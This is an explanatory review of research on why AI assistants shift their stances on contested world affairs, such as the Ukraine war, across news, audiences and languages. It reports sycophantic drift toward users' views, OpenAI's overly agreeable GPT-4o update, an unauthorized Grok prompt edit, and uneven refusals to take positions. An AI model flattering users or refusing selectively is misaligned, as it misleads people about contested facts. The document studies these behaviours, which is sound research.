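# Do AI assistants change their answers on contested world affairs with the news and the audience?

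## How an assistant comes to take a position, and what can change it

Companies build AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok around large language models, programs that generate text one small piece at a time. People ask these assistants about wars, disputed borders and government policy, and they do not always give the same answer to the same question.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter from a yearly international survey, puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10% of respondents, up from 7% in 2025. Use is higher in the youngest age group, at 17%, and only 1% of all respondents call chatbots their main source of news. Press Gazette noted that the number is not rising in Britain and the United States. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions and a third ask whether a news source is reliable. The pool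 of possible users is very large, since ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026).

### One question, asked five ways

How much responsibility does NATO's expansion bear for the full-scale war in Ukraine? The Oxford researcher Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, put a version of this to three models. It is a contested question, meaning one on which informed people disagree about values, about interpretation, or about facts not yet established. A curious user could put it to a single assistant in five pairs:

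- in the week before a ceasefire, and again in the week after;
- with web search switched off, and then on;
- after mentioning that they are Polish, and then, in a fresh chat, that they are Serbian;
- in neutral words, and then as "Why won't anyone admit that NATO provoked this war?";
- in Ukrainian, and then in Russian.

The two answers in a pair may differ in their factual claims, with one describing the fighting as ongoing and the other as over. They may differ in judgment, with one calling NATO's role substantial and the other calling it minor. Or they may agree on the facts and the judgment and differ only in emphasis and wording, so that one opens with NATO's promises to Ukraine and the other with Russian troops crossing the border.

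The assistant may also decline to answer in one case and not in the other. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites Urman and Makhortykh, who found that Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. Timoneda also counts as a refusal any answer that discusses the topic but takes no position. Such answers are common on contested questions, and an audit that recorded only explicit refusals would miss them.

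It helps to separate these differences, because correcting a date after the ceasefire is not bias, and putting a verdict in warmer words does not change it. An answer's *stance* is the position it supports, whatever the model may be said to "believe". *Drift* is any change in stance on the same question between two occasions or two audiences, whatever the cause. Some drift is a warranted update, which new evidence justifies in both direction and size. In the last three pairs above, though, the user supplies no evidence. Those pairs differ in an *audience cue*, which is anything in the conversation that signals who is asking, such as a stated nationality, loaded wording or the language itself.

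### The layers behind an answer

A developer first pretrains the model on a huge collection of text, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that make it up) until the model predicts the next piece of text well. The mix of text affects how the model answers political questions. Chupilkin cites a 2026 *Nature* paper in which Waight and colleagues found Chinese state-coordinated media in training datasets and showed that extra pretraining on such material can shift a model's responses.

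The collection of training text also ends at a certain date, the training cutoff, and the weights hold no record of events after it. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, a journalist at *Wired* asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Perplexity also got it wrong, while Claude and Google's assistant did not, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. ChatGPT's reply is what one would expect from a model working from its weights alone.

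A model that has only been pretrained is a poor assistant. Given a question about the capital of France, it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Developers therefore train it further on example questions paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning. They then train it on human preferences, usually through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In the version Timoneda describes, human raters rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and then adjusts the assistant's model to produce answers that score highly. Political choices are explicit at this stage, because someone has to write down which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that do this.

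When a model is used in a product, the developer places a *system prompt* before every conversation. These standing instructions, which the user normally does not see, can supply both facts and rules about stance. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for some weeks. In the system prompt for another model, Claude Opus 5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic gives the dates, explains that they fall after the training cutoff, and tells the model to treat the controls "like any other current political topic", with a fair account and no personal opinions. Developers can also add classifiers that block a request before the model receives it, and filters that alter an answer before the user sees it.

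*Retrieval* means fetching documents, such as news articles, and placing them in the model's input before it answers. This lets an assistant describe a ceasefire that happened yesterday, but it also makes the answer depend on which articles the search returned.

Then there is stored information about the user. The settings listed in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) include web search, reference to past chats and a memory built from chat history, all of which the user can switch on or off. Two people who type the same words may therefore be sending the model rather different inputs. An outsider cannot easily check how different. Anthropic publishes its core prompt, but when Willison questioned Claude about it, the model described further blocks of instructions for memory, past chats and search that depend on the session and that Anthropic has not published. (This is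 the model's own account of its input, so some caution is in order.)

Stored information about a user can greatly affect how readily an assistant agrees with them. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages that invite unwarranted agreement, each tailored to an invented user. They tested 14 models on these messages with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message. The profile raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points on average, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile made little difference. The messages dealt with facts, morals and the users' own work and self-image, so applying the result to questions about wars is an extrapolation.

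The last layer is the conversation, meaning the current question and everything the user typed before it. A user can reveal a view over several turns without ever stating it.

### What can change overnight

Pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training all shape the model's weights, which change only when the developer ships a new model. Everything else that affects an answer is text or software around the model, and can change between one question and the next.

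The clearest demonstration that editing an assistant's prompt can change its answers comes from xAI's Grok. At about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May 2025, somebody modified the prompt of the Grok bot on X so that it would give a set response on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Grok began talking about "white genocide" and stopped within a few hours. xAI called the change unauthorized. Two months later, the company itself instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, described the complaints that followed. Those complaints are much weaker evidence than the May episode, in which the odd behaviour appeared and disappeared with a known edit.

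The model behind an assistant can change within days while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a bad update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The company rolled out the update over a Thursday and Friday in April 2025. By Sunday it had decided that the new version was too eager to please, and it edited the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. A user could have used three configurations within a week, all called GPT-4o. OpenAI had made five major updates under that name in about a year, and admitted that it had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. If an assistant's answer about Ukraine changes after a week of heavy news, the model or its system prompt may have changed too.

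### Sycophancy, and where it comes from

*Accommodation* is a change in stance toward the view the model attributes to the user. It can be reasonable, for instance when the user pastes in a document the model had not received before. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to accommodate without such a reason, and *sycophantic drift* is accommodation beyond what the user's evidence justifies. It is sycophantic drift if the Polish and the Serbian user each give only their nationality and each get the view common in their own country, even though nobody can prove either answer wrong.

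The usual explanation is that people tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model trained to please human raters learns to agree. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters do prefer such answers, using 15,000 pairs of answers in which raters had already picked the better one. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

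A modest preference can still grow in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work with the standard idealised description of preference training, in which the trained model is a reweighted copy of the original:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gave answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before this training, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ measures how hard the developer optimises. Suppose every agreeing answer earns the same reward, all other answers earn slightly less, and the gap multiplied by $\beta$ is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e$, about 2.7. A model that used to agree half the time now agrees 73% of the time, while one that used to agree 2% of the time now agrees only about 5% of the time.

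So the effect is largest where the model was undecided, as one would expect it to be on many contested questions. The bias can also favour either side. Shapira and colleagues note that raters can prefer responses that agree with the prompt, even when different prompts express opposite views of the same topic. A model trained on such ratings could therefore lean toward Moscow for one user and toward Kyiv for the next.

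To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests or presses for a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On the rest, the correcting responses scored higher, and stronger optimisation made the language model less sycophantic on those prompts.

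Two later studies suggest that raters have been blamed too much. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often raters in three preference datasets preferred the more agreeable answer and how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The first rate was higher by 10.6 percentage points in the dataset Sharma's team had used, 8.6 in a second and 1.5 in a third, whose raters came from five countries. Much of this gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But the gap was larger for contested moral and interpersonal claims, at 14.7, 19.6 and 3.3 points respectively, so this defence of the raters is weaker for contested questions than for the data as a whole.

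The other challenge comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which tested three small open models after each stage of training. In one test, a user describes their background and opinions and then asks the model to pick a side on a question of politics, philosophy or language technology. A score of 50% would mean no lean toward the user. The models scored about 72% straight after pretraining and between 80 and 92% after instruction tuning, before any preference training. Across three such tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases.

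This does not fully rule out raters' preferences as a cause, because larger models that had themselves been through preference training wrote many of the instruction-tuning examples. The April update to GPT-4o also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. It seems safe to conclude that preference training can amplify sycophancy but is not its only source. How much it contributes in the big commercial assistants is unknown, because their makers do not release the intermediate versions that a test like Yang's requires. None of these studies looks specifically at questions about international conflicts.

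### One answer is one draw

The same language model can also give answers with different stances to the same input, because its text is chosen partly at random. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the first sentence comes out as "NATO's expansion played a significant role" instead of "a limited role", the rest of the answer has to follow from that claim.

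If an assistant calls NATO's role minor in 70% of its answers and substantial in 30%, two answers to the same question will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Someone who asked once before the ceasefire and once after would therefore often see a change even if the ceasefire had no effect. Even with ten answers, the estimate of the 70% would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

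An assistant's answers can differ even when nothing relevant has changed, and the amount by which they differ is called the noise floor. Researchers deal with this by asking the same questions many times. Chupilkin put twenty statements about the war to three models in 112 languages, ten times each, for a total of 67,200 scores. Each language's average is based on 600 scores, which makes it steady enough to compare with another language's. A screenshot of two conflicting replies is not enough to estimate the noise floor.

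## Five explanations for why answers differ

Asking a question many times can show that an assistant's answers differ by more than random variation, but not why. Researchers have proposed five explanations: steady positions with small variation around them, adapting to the user, dependence on sources, developers' policies, and flaws in measurement. Most of the studies behind these explanations deal with domestic politics, so applying them to wars and borders is partly extrapolation.

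### Steady positions

Some researchers think answers vary less than the anecdotes suggest. A week of headlines adds very little to the many years of text that a model has learned from. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) gives this as a reason to consult chatbots about policy, since their judgments draw on accumulated knowledge and not on the emotions of a few people reacting to events. Vasilyev asked chatbots about US presidents every day for a month and found that waiting 25 days generally changed a score less than switching to another chatbot did.

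One explanation is that answers vary much more between models than within a single model. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance in political test results and phrasing explained under 2%. These percentages depend on which models the researchers include, because a more varied set makes phrasing look less important. Even if phrasing has a small effect on average, it can still flip the answers to a few questions.

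Steadiness also has several meanings. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, define it as the similarity of answers across paraphrases of a question, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and translations. They found models relatively consistent on all four, but less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving, which makes it harder to extend the argument to a contested topic such as Crimea.

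### Accommodation to the user

Survey researchers have long known that people give different answers to different interviewers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue that models trained on human preferences do something similar, inferring from the prompt who is asking and what that person would like to hear, and shifting their answers in that direction.

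The argument applies even to prompts that don't say who is asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the likely asker of a multiple-choice political question, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. A score that stays the same over hundreds of repeats may therefore show only that the model accommodates the same imagined researcher every time. This seriously challenges the steady-position view, because much of the evidence for steadiness comes from such questionnaires.

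One objection is that a model could read the experiment's prompt, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", as an instruction to write like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that even when no identity was stated, models asked what the user wanted to hear picked the answer Democrats prefer 75% of the time, so they produce expectations about the asker without being instructed to. The reply has some force, but a model's report of what it expects is weak evidence about what drives its answers. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge this and accept that instruction-following almost certainly plays some part.

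Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, defend a broader version, which they call *ideological mimicry*. The stance shifts toward whatever political position the interaction signals, and they suggest a different mechanism for each kind of signal:

- Vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants", may work through associations in the training text.
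- An assumption built into the question, such as that immigration strains public services, may work like the framing effects that psychologists find in people.
- A description of the user may work through preference training.

The vocabulary mechanism doesn't require the model to infer anything about the user. If most articles that say "special military operation" defend Russia's war, a model that continues text in the usual way will tend to defend it too. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not isolate these causes. Their account of mimicry, like Törnberg and Schimmel's, predicts which way an answer will shift, so an answer that changes with the wording but in no consistent direction does not count as mimicry.

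### Following the sources

An assistant that searches the web should change its answer when the articles it finds change. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) call a model *open-minded* on an issue if two different sets of arguments lead it to different positions while the question stays neutral. They take this ideal from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, but do not say how open-minded a model should be. Open-mindedness also makes an assistant easy to manipulate, because anyone who controls an authoritative source or its search ranking can change what the assistant tells its users.

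The training text can also act as a source, though a slower one. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) argues that countries claiming the same land often speak different languages, so the training text in each language may contain a different account of who owns it. A model can then assign Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, to Spain in Spanish and to Morocco in Arabic. A bilingual person would probably notice the conflict and settle on one answer. Chupilkin suggests that each side's wartime messages about Ukraine similarly spread into other languages and from there into training text, but does not trace any particular message.

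*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) argues against attributing such differences to the developer, because models shift in the same direction in Mandarin whatever country their developer is in. This makes the training text a more likely cause than any one company's rules. The models may still be accommodating the user, however, because developers in different countries use similar preference training, and a prompt in Mandarin gives a clue about the user as well as drawing on Mandarin training text.

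Documents only partly determine a model's answer. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave models Wikipedia passages about disputed territories and found that models can interpret the same passages selectively to fit different conclusions.

### Developer policy and speech regimes

Timoneda argues that an assistant's political behaviour is not a position at all. It is a *speech regime*, meaning a policy over whom to answer and what to say, given the topic and what the system knows about the user. In symbols, the regime is

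$$\pi(e, s, \tau \mid u, t)$$

where $u$ is the political identity that the system infers and $t$ is the topic. The regime determines engagement $e$ (whether the system takes a position), stance $s$, and transmission $\tau$, which covers what an answer conveys without taking a position, for example through the wording of a refusal. A newspaper's editorial policy is the special case in which $u$ makes no difference, because every reader gets the same page.

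Timoneda distinguishes five types:

- A *fixed-position* system answers most users and gives them all the same view.
- An *engager* answers most users, but its stance moves with the user.
- An *abstainer* declines to take a position with nearly everyone.
- A *selective abstainer* declines most users but answers some of them, depending on their views.
- A *conditional engager* rarely answers, and its stance moves with the user when it does.

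An engager, an abstainer and a fixed-position system that always gives a balanced answer could all average 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. An audit that reported only the average would make all three look centrist, even though the engager tells liberals and conservatives opposite things.

Answers differ because each way of responding has different drawbacks for the company. Journalists can quote a direct answer about Catalan independence as the company's own position, and because answers are sampled randomly, an assistant that gives thousands of acceptable ones will also give a few unacceptable ones. Agreeing with every user avoids some of this trouble but looks like manipulation when two users compare answers. Refusing is safer but less helpful. These drawbacks vary by topic, because agreeing about pineapple on pizza carries no risk, while strong evidence makes a firm answer on climate change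 easier to defend. They also vary by company, since Chinese law restricts political content and American firms face partisan scrutiny at home.

Companies that want neutrality may still fail to achieve it. Their rules mostly cover direct answers, and a user who gets a refusal cannot tell that someone else got an answer. This unequal treatment is visible only when conversations are compared, so it can go unnoticed for a long time.

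The concept of a speech regime is weak because it is so broad. Timoneda counts both the rules a developer writes and the behaviour that emerges from training without anyone having chosen it. On that definition almost any pattern of answers is a speech regime, including pure accommodation, so the term describes behaviour without explaining it. To compete with the other explanations, the developer-policy explanation has to predict that differences in answers depend on how damaging an answer could be for the developer, vary between companies, and can change abruptly with a new release.

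### Measurement artefacts

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 propositions and no neutral option. Ten of the studies used prompts that pressed the model to choose an option. Röttger and colleagues objected that a side the model picks only when forced is weak evidence of its position. The answers changed when they varied how strongly the prompts forced a choice, the wording and the format, so they advised researchers to limit their claims to the specific setting they tested.

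They tested models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation, and thought it plausible that later ones would be more consistent. But recent models raise the same concern. Barmettler found that they lean left on a questionnaire but side more with centrist parties on real Swiss referendums. A test's mix of questions can also affect the result. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 right-wing propositions and 20 left-wing ones in the Political Compass Test, so a model that tends to agree with everything will score further right than it should.

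Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute the problem to scoring. A rigid scoring rule may look for one exact phrase and mark a correct answer wrong because the model worded it differently. Rewording the question can then change the score by changing the model's phrasing, even if the content of its answer stays the same. When they used a language model to score the answers (an LLM judge), much of the apparent sensitivity to wording disappeared. However, their test questions had correct answers, and an LLM judge scoring answers on a contested topic such as NATO has no answer key to compare them with.

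Röttger and colleagues argue that the answers do change, and that it may make no sense to speak of the model's position outside a particular setting. Hua and colleagues find nearly the opposite, that the content hardly changes and the scoring rule produces most of the apparent change. If that finding also held for contested questions, it would support the view that models have steady positions.

### How the explanations combine

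Nothing forces a choice of only one explanation. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that a single audit score already mixes the model's default lean, its accommodation to the inferred user, and the composition of the test. A simplified equation shows how the rest fits in:

$$y = b + a\,u + c\,d + m + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the measured stance, $b$ is the model's default position, $u$ is the lean of the inferred user, $d$ is the lean of the documents in the input, $m$ is the effect of format, wording and scoring, and $\varepsilon$ is the randomness of sampling. If positions are steady, $b$ dominates. Accommodation means a large $a$, and following retrieved documents means a large $c$. Training text affects $b$, which may therefore differ between languages. Developer policy helps set $a$, $b$ and $c$ for each topic and determines whether there is a stance to measure.

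In real assistants, the terms affect one another. Claude Opus 4 often refused to take sides on contentious American issues, but Triedman and Shmatikov found that it refused far less often when the prompt contained any arguments, even balanced ones. The arguments changed whether the model answered, as well as what it said.

Differences between languages are the hardest to explain. A question about Ceuta in Arabic draws on Arabic training text, may bring Arabic pages into the search results, and suggests that the user could be Moroccan. Li and colleagues attribute their result to the training text but also compare it to sycophancy. A difference between answers in two languages is therefore poor evidence for any one explanation unless the researcher varies the documents and the user's stated nationality separately.

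### What each explanation predicts

Four tests can help distinguish between the explanations. Each changes a single element and repeats the question often enough to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

In the test of mirrored identities, two users with opposite loyalties ask the same question and supply no evidence. Under accommodation, each answer should move toward its user's side. If the default answer is already close to one side, that user's answer has little room to move, so the test also needs a third user, who reveals no loyalty, to establish the default. If the change is instead an artefact of a longer prompt, both identities might push the answer the same way.

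Under source-following, an assistant's answer should change when researchers swap the source documents, no matter who appears to have supplied them. Under accommodation, the answer should change mainly when the user pastes the document into the chat, because the choice of document then hints at the user's own view.

Testing the effect of a model update apart from the news requires asking the same questions, with the same documents, before and after a release. The steady-position explanation strictly applies to a single model, but a successor trained on mostly the same text should have similar defaults. The developer-policy explanation allows for a sudden change, possibly only in refusals or only for one group of users. This test is difficult to run on consumer products because they can change without users noticing. Vasilyev identified three changes to chatbot services within a month that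 were barely visible or invisible in the interface.

Under four of the five explanations, a neutral rewording, such as "view" in place of "opinion", should have no effect unless it accidentally changes something else, like the search results. The artefact explanation predicts that answers will change from one wording to the next, but with no overall *directional shift*, which is the part of a change that goes consistently toward one side.

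| Explanation | Mirrored user identities | Swapped source documents | Model update with no news | Neutral rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady position | Same stance for both users | Same stance, perhaps with different facts | Little change | No change beyond the noise floor |
| Accommodation | Each answer moves toward its user | Change mainly if the user supplied the document | Default stays similar; the pull toward users may grow or shrink | No change unless the wording hints at the user |
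| Source-following | No change if the documents stay the same | Stance follows the documents in both directions | No change unless the training text differs | No change unless the search results differ |
| Developer policy | Varies by topic and company; one user may get a refusal | Stance follows the documents only where policy allows | Possible sudden jump, mostly on sensitive topics | No change unless the wording triggers a filter |
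| Measurement artefact | Change disappears in another format, or goes the same way for both users | Change depends on answer format or document order | Change disappears under better scoring | Changes with no consistent direction |

Comparing answers to users with mirrored identities cannot by itself separate a system's accommodation of users from a developer's policy of permitting it. Researchers also have to compare topics, which is why Timoneda had users ask about pineapple on pizza as well. All six systems moved toward the user on that question, including those that almost never took a position on abortion. Their restraint on abortion therefore cannot come from an inability to adapt to the user.

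## When should an answer change?

To tell a warranted update from sycophantic drift, we need to know how large a change in stance the evidence justifies. Probability theory offers a way to work that out.

### Bayes' rule as a test

Suppose a missile has hit a market, and the claim in dispute is that country A's army fired it. An assistant that puts the probability at 60% is giving odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Bayes' rule describes how evidence $E$ should change the odds on a claim $H$:

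$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} \;=\; \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

The odds that a claim is true after seeing new evidence (the posterior odds) equal the odds before seeing it (the prior odds) times the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Now a news agency reports that the fragments match a type of missile A uses. Suppose such a report would appear 60% of the time if A fired the missile and 20% of the time if somebody else did. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds that A fired it rise from 1.5 to 4.5, and the probability rises from 60% to about 82%. An assistant that retrieves this report is justified in changing its estimate by that much.

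Suppose instead that there is no report, and the user only mentions coming from country B, which is at war with A. People from B will ask about the strike no matter who fired the missile, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the answer should stay at about 60%. If it rises to 75%, all 15 points are sycophantic drift. That rise doubles the odds, so the assistant has in effect treated the user's nationality as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, nearly as strong as the agency's report.

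An assistant can also overreact to real evidence from a user. The agency's report justifies raising the probability from 60% to 82%, so if a user pastes it in and the assistant goes to 95%, the other 13 points are drift. An assistant that stays at 60% after reading the report is 22 points too low. Some statements sound like evidence but should barely change the answer. A's defence ministry would probably deny the strike either way, say 95% of the time if A is guilty and 99% if it is innocent, so its denial should lower the probability only from 60% to 59%.

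The rule is easy to misuse when several articles report the same thing. If three articles each had a ratio of 3 and were independent, the odds would be 1.5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 40.5, or about 98%. But if two of them copied the third, a wire report, they would have appeared whether or not A fired the missile. Once the assistant has counted the original, the copies have a ratio of 1 and the right answer is still 82%. Real cases often fall in between. If an editor calls a second source before reprinting the story, and that check is worth a ratio of 1.5, the answer should be 87%. This matters for assistants that search the web, because a search can easily return one wire report under ten headlines.

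Nobody can look up the 60% and 20% used above. Two sensible people could choose different numbers and reach different conclusions, so the rule does not give a single correct answer on who fired the missile. But it does require the assistant to give a user from A and a user from B the same probability if neither supplies evidence. If the probabilities differ, at least one of the answers has changed for no good reason.

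### BASIL: taking the numbers from the model

Many tests of sycophancy avoid the problem by using questions with known answers. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes a benchmark that separates *progressive* sycophancy, in which giving in to the user happens to produce a correct answer, from *regressive* sycophancy, in which it produces a wrong one. That distinction requires an answer key, which is not available for a disputed strike.

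Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, got around this by asking the model itself for the numbers. For an outcome $X$ and a piece of evidence $E$, they asked for four probabilities:

1. the probability of $X$, before any evidence;
2. the probability of $E$ if $X$ is true;
3. the probability of $E$ if $X$ is false;
4. the probability of $X$ given $E$.

The first three determine what the fourth ought to be:

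$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{\hat P(E \mid X)\,\hat P(X)}{\hat P(E \mid X)\,\hat P(X) + \hat P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1 - \hat P(X))}$$

The hats mark probabilities that the model stated, and $P^*$ is the answer that would be consistent with them. Atwell and colleagues call these probabilities the model's "beliefs", but they make no claim about what goes on inside the model.

They then asked the fourth question in three ways. In the *Abstract* version, the prompt tells the model to suppose that $E$ happens and gives nobody's opinion. In the *Third-party* version, a named person believes $X$ because of $E$. In the *User* version, the prompt says "I believe" instead of naming someone. Somebody else's opinion can be evidence, so a model that shifts its answer in the *Third-party* version may be behaving reasonably. But the user's opinion should count about as much as a stranger's, so any further shift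 in the *User* version is a sign of sycophancy.

The *descriptive metric* measures that movement as a change in the logarithm of the odds:

$$\text{LOC}_{\text{user}} = \log \frac{\hat P^{\text{user}}}{1 - \hat P^{\text{user}}} - \log \frac{\hat P^{\text{third}}}{1 - \hat P^{\text{third}}}$$

Here $\hat P^{\text{third}}$ and $\hat P^{\text{user}}$ are the model's answers in the Third-party and User versions. A value of 0.69 means that the odds doubled, as they did for the user from country B. The *normative metric* measures whether the user's opinion moves the stated answer closer to or further from $P^*$. It compares the typical error (the root mean square of the gaps between the stated answer and $P^*$) with and without the opinion.

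The model had three tasks. In the first, it read part of a conversation, such as a negotiation or an argument between Wikipedia editors, and forecast how it would end. In the second, it judged whether an action was moral. For example, Anna skips her friend's wedding because it is too far away, and the evidence might be that she supports three children and cannot take more days off. In the third, it judged whether a behaviour was socially acceptable, and the evidence was the country where it took place. A GPT-5 model wrote the evidence for the first two tasks. Two annotators checked a sample and approved about 92% of the evidence on morality and 77% of the evidence on conversations.

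The table gives the average shifts for the six models. To show how large the user shift is, the last column applies it to a 60% answer.

| Model | Shift from no opinion to a third party's | Further shift when the opinion is the user's | The same further shift, asking five times | What the user shift does to a 60% answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 83% |
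| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 74% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 68% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 62% |

Every model moved further toward an opinion when it was the user's than when it was someone else's. This extra movement, the user shift, was statistically significant for every model but small for the two commercial ones. GPT-4o mini moved mostly at the earlier step, when the prompt first mentioned anyone's opinion. That could be a sensible response to testimony. It could also be a weaker form of sycophancy because, as Atwell and colleagues point out, mentioning only one side's opinion suggests that the user leans that way. The user shift may therefore understate the total sycophancy. For the smallest Llama model, the size of the effect also depended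 heavily on how the researchers asked. It fell from 1.16 to 0.35 when they asked each question five times with some randomness in the answers.

The models' stated answers were inconsistent with their own numbers even when the prompt included nobody's opinion. The typical gap between a model's stated answer and the one its numbers implied ranged from 20 points for GPT-4o mini to 45 points for Mistral. Across all cases, adding the user's opinion increased this error for some models and reduced it for others.

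Atwell and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they split the cases by whether the model over-updated or under-updated on the evidence. Suppose a model's own numbers imply 82%. If it over-updates and says 90%, a user who pushes it to 95% increases the error from 8 points to 13. If it under-updates and says 70%, a user who pushes it to 78% reduces the error from 12 points to 4. When models over-updated, the user's opinion raised the typical error by 3 points (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 21 points (the larger Llama model). When they under-updated, it lowered the typical error by 9 to 36 points.

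In the first result, the error had to grow by definition, because Atwell and colleagues selected cases in which the answer was already too high and the user's opinion raised it further. The experiment shows how much it grew. The researchers rightly do not count the second result as an improvement in reasoning, because the model got closer to the right number for the wrong reason. In the tasks on morality and conversations, the evidence was also written to favour the outcome that the user believed in. A user who believed the opposite would presumably have pulled the under-updating model further from the right answer, so the apparent benefit may just be a consequence of which users the experiment included.

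BASIL tests only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. A model trained mostly on one country's war propaganda could start at 5% on the missile claim, update perfectly from there, and pass with no error. Atwell and colleagues correct the starting probabilities in part of their work, but this requires known outcomes. None of the three tasks concerns international politics, and the models tested are small or among a company's cheaper ones. BASIL is therefore better evidence that researchers can separate sycophancy from updating than of how sycophantic today's leading assistants are when people ask about wars.

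### Hard cases

Sometimes a user's background really is evidence. Suppose the user writes, "I live two streets from the market, and the missile came in from the east", where A's army is. If a genuine resident would give this account 80% of the time when A was responsible and 20% of the time when it was not, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the answer should rise from 60% to 86%. But the assistant cannot check where the user lives. If half of the people who send such messages would send them whatever had happened, the ratio falls to 1.5:

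$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{0.9}{0.6} = 1.5$$

The answer should then rise only to 69%. It should rise by the same amount if the user says the account came from a neighbour, which is the comparison BASIL makes. If the user repeats the account more angrily three messages later, the answer should not change, for the same reason that a reprinted article should not change it.

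Nationality alone is rarely a reason to change an answer. An assistant can learn from a Serbian who lived through the NATO bombing of 1999 what it was like and how Serbs talk about NATO, but that person is no better placed than anyone else to say who fired a missile in Ukraine.

Questions of value, such as whether Ukraine should give up territory in exchange for peace, are harder. Whether a ceasefire would hold is a factual part of that question, and evidence about it should change the answer in the usual way. But a report can't make one way of weighing lives against sovereignty three times likelier. Atwell and colleagues applied their method to morality anyway, on the grounds that a set of probabilities can be inconsistent even where there is no agreed truth. That is correct, but it is hard to say what a 70% probability that an action is moral means. It could be a forecast of how many people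 would approve, in which case it has a true answer, or a degree of approval, in which case it is not obvious that Bayes' rule applies.

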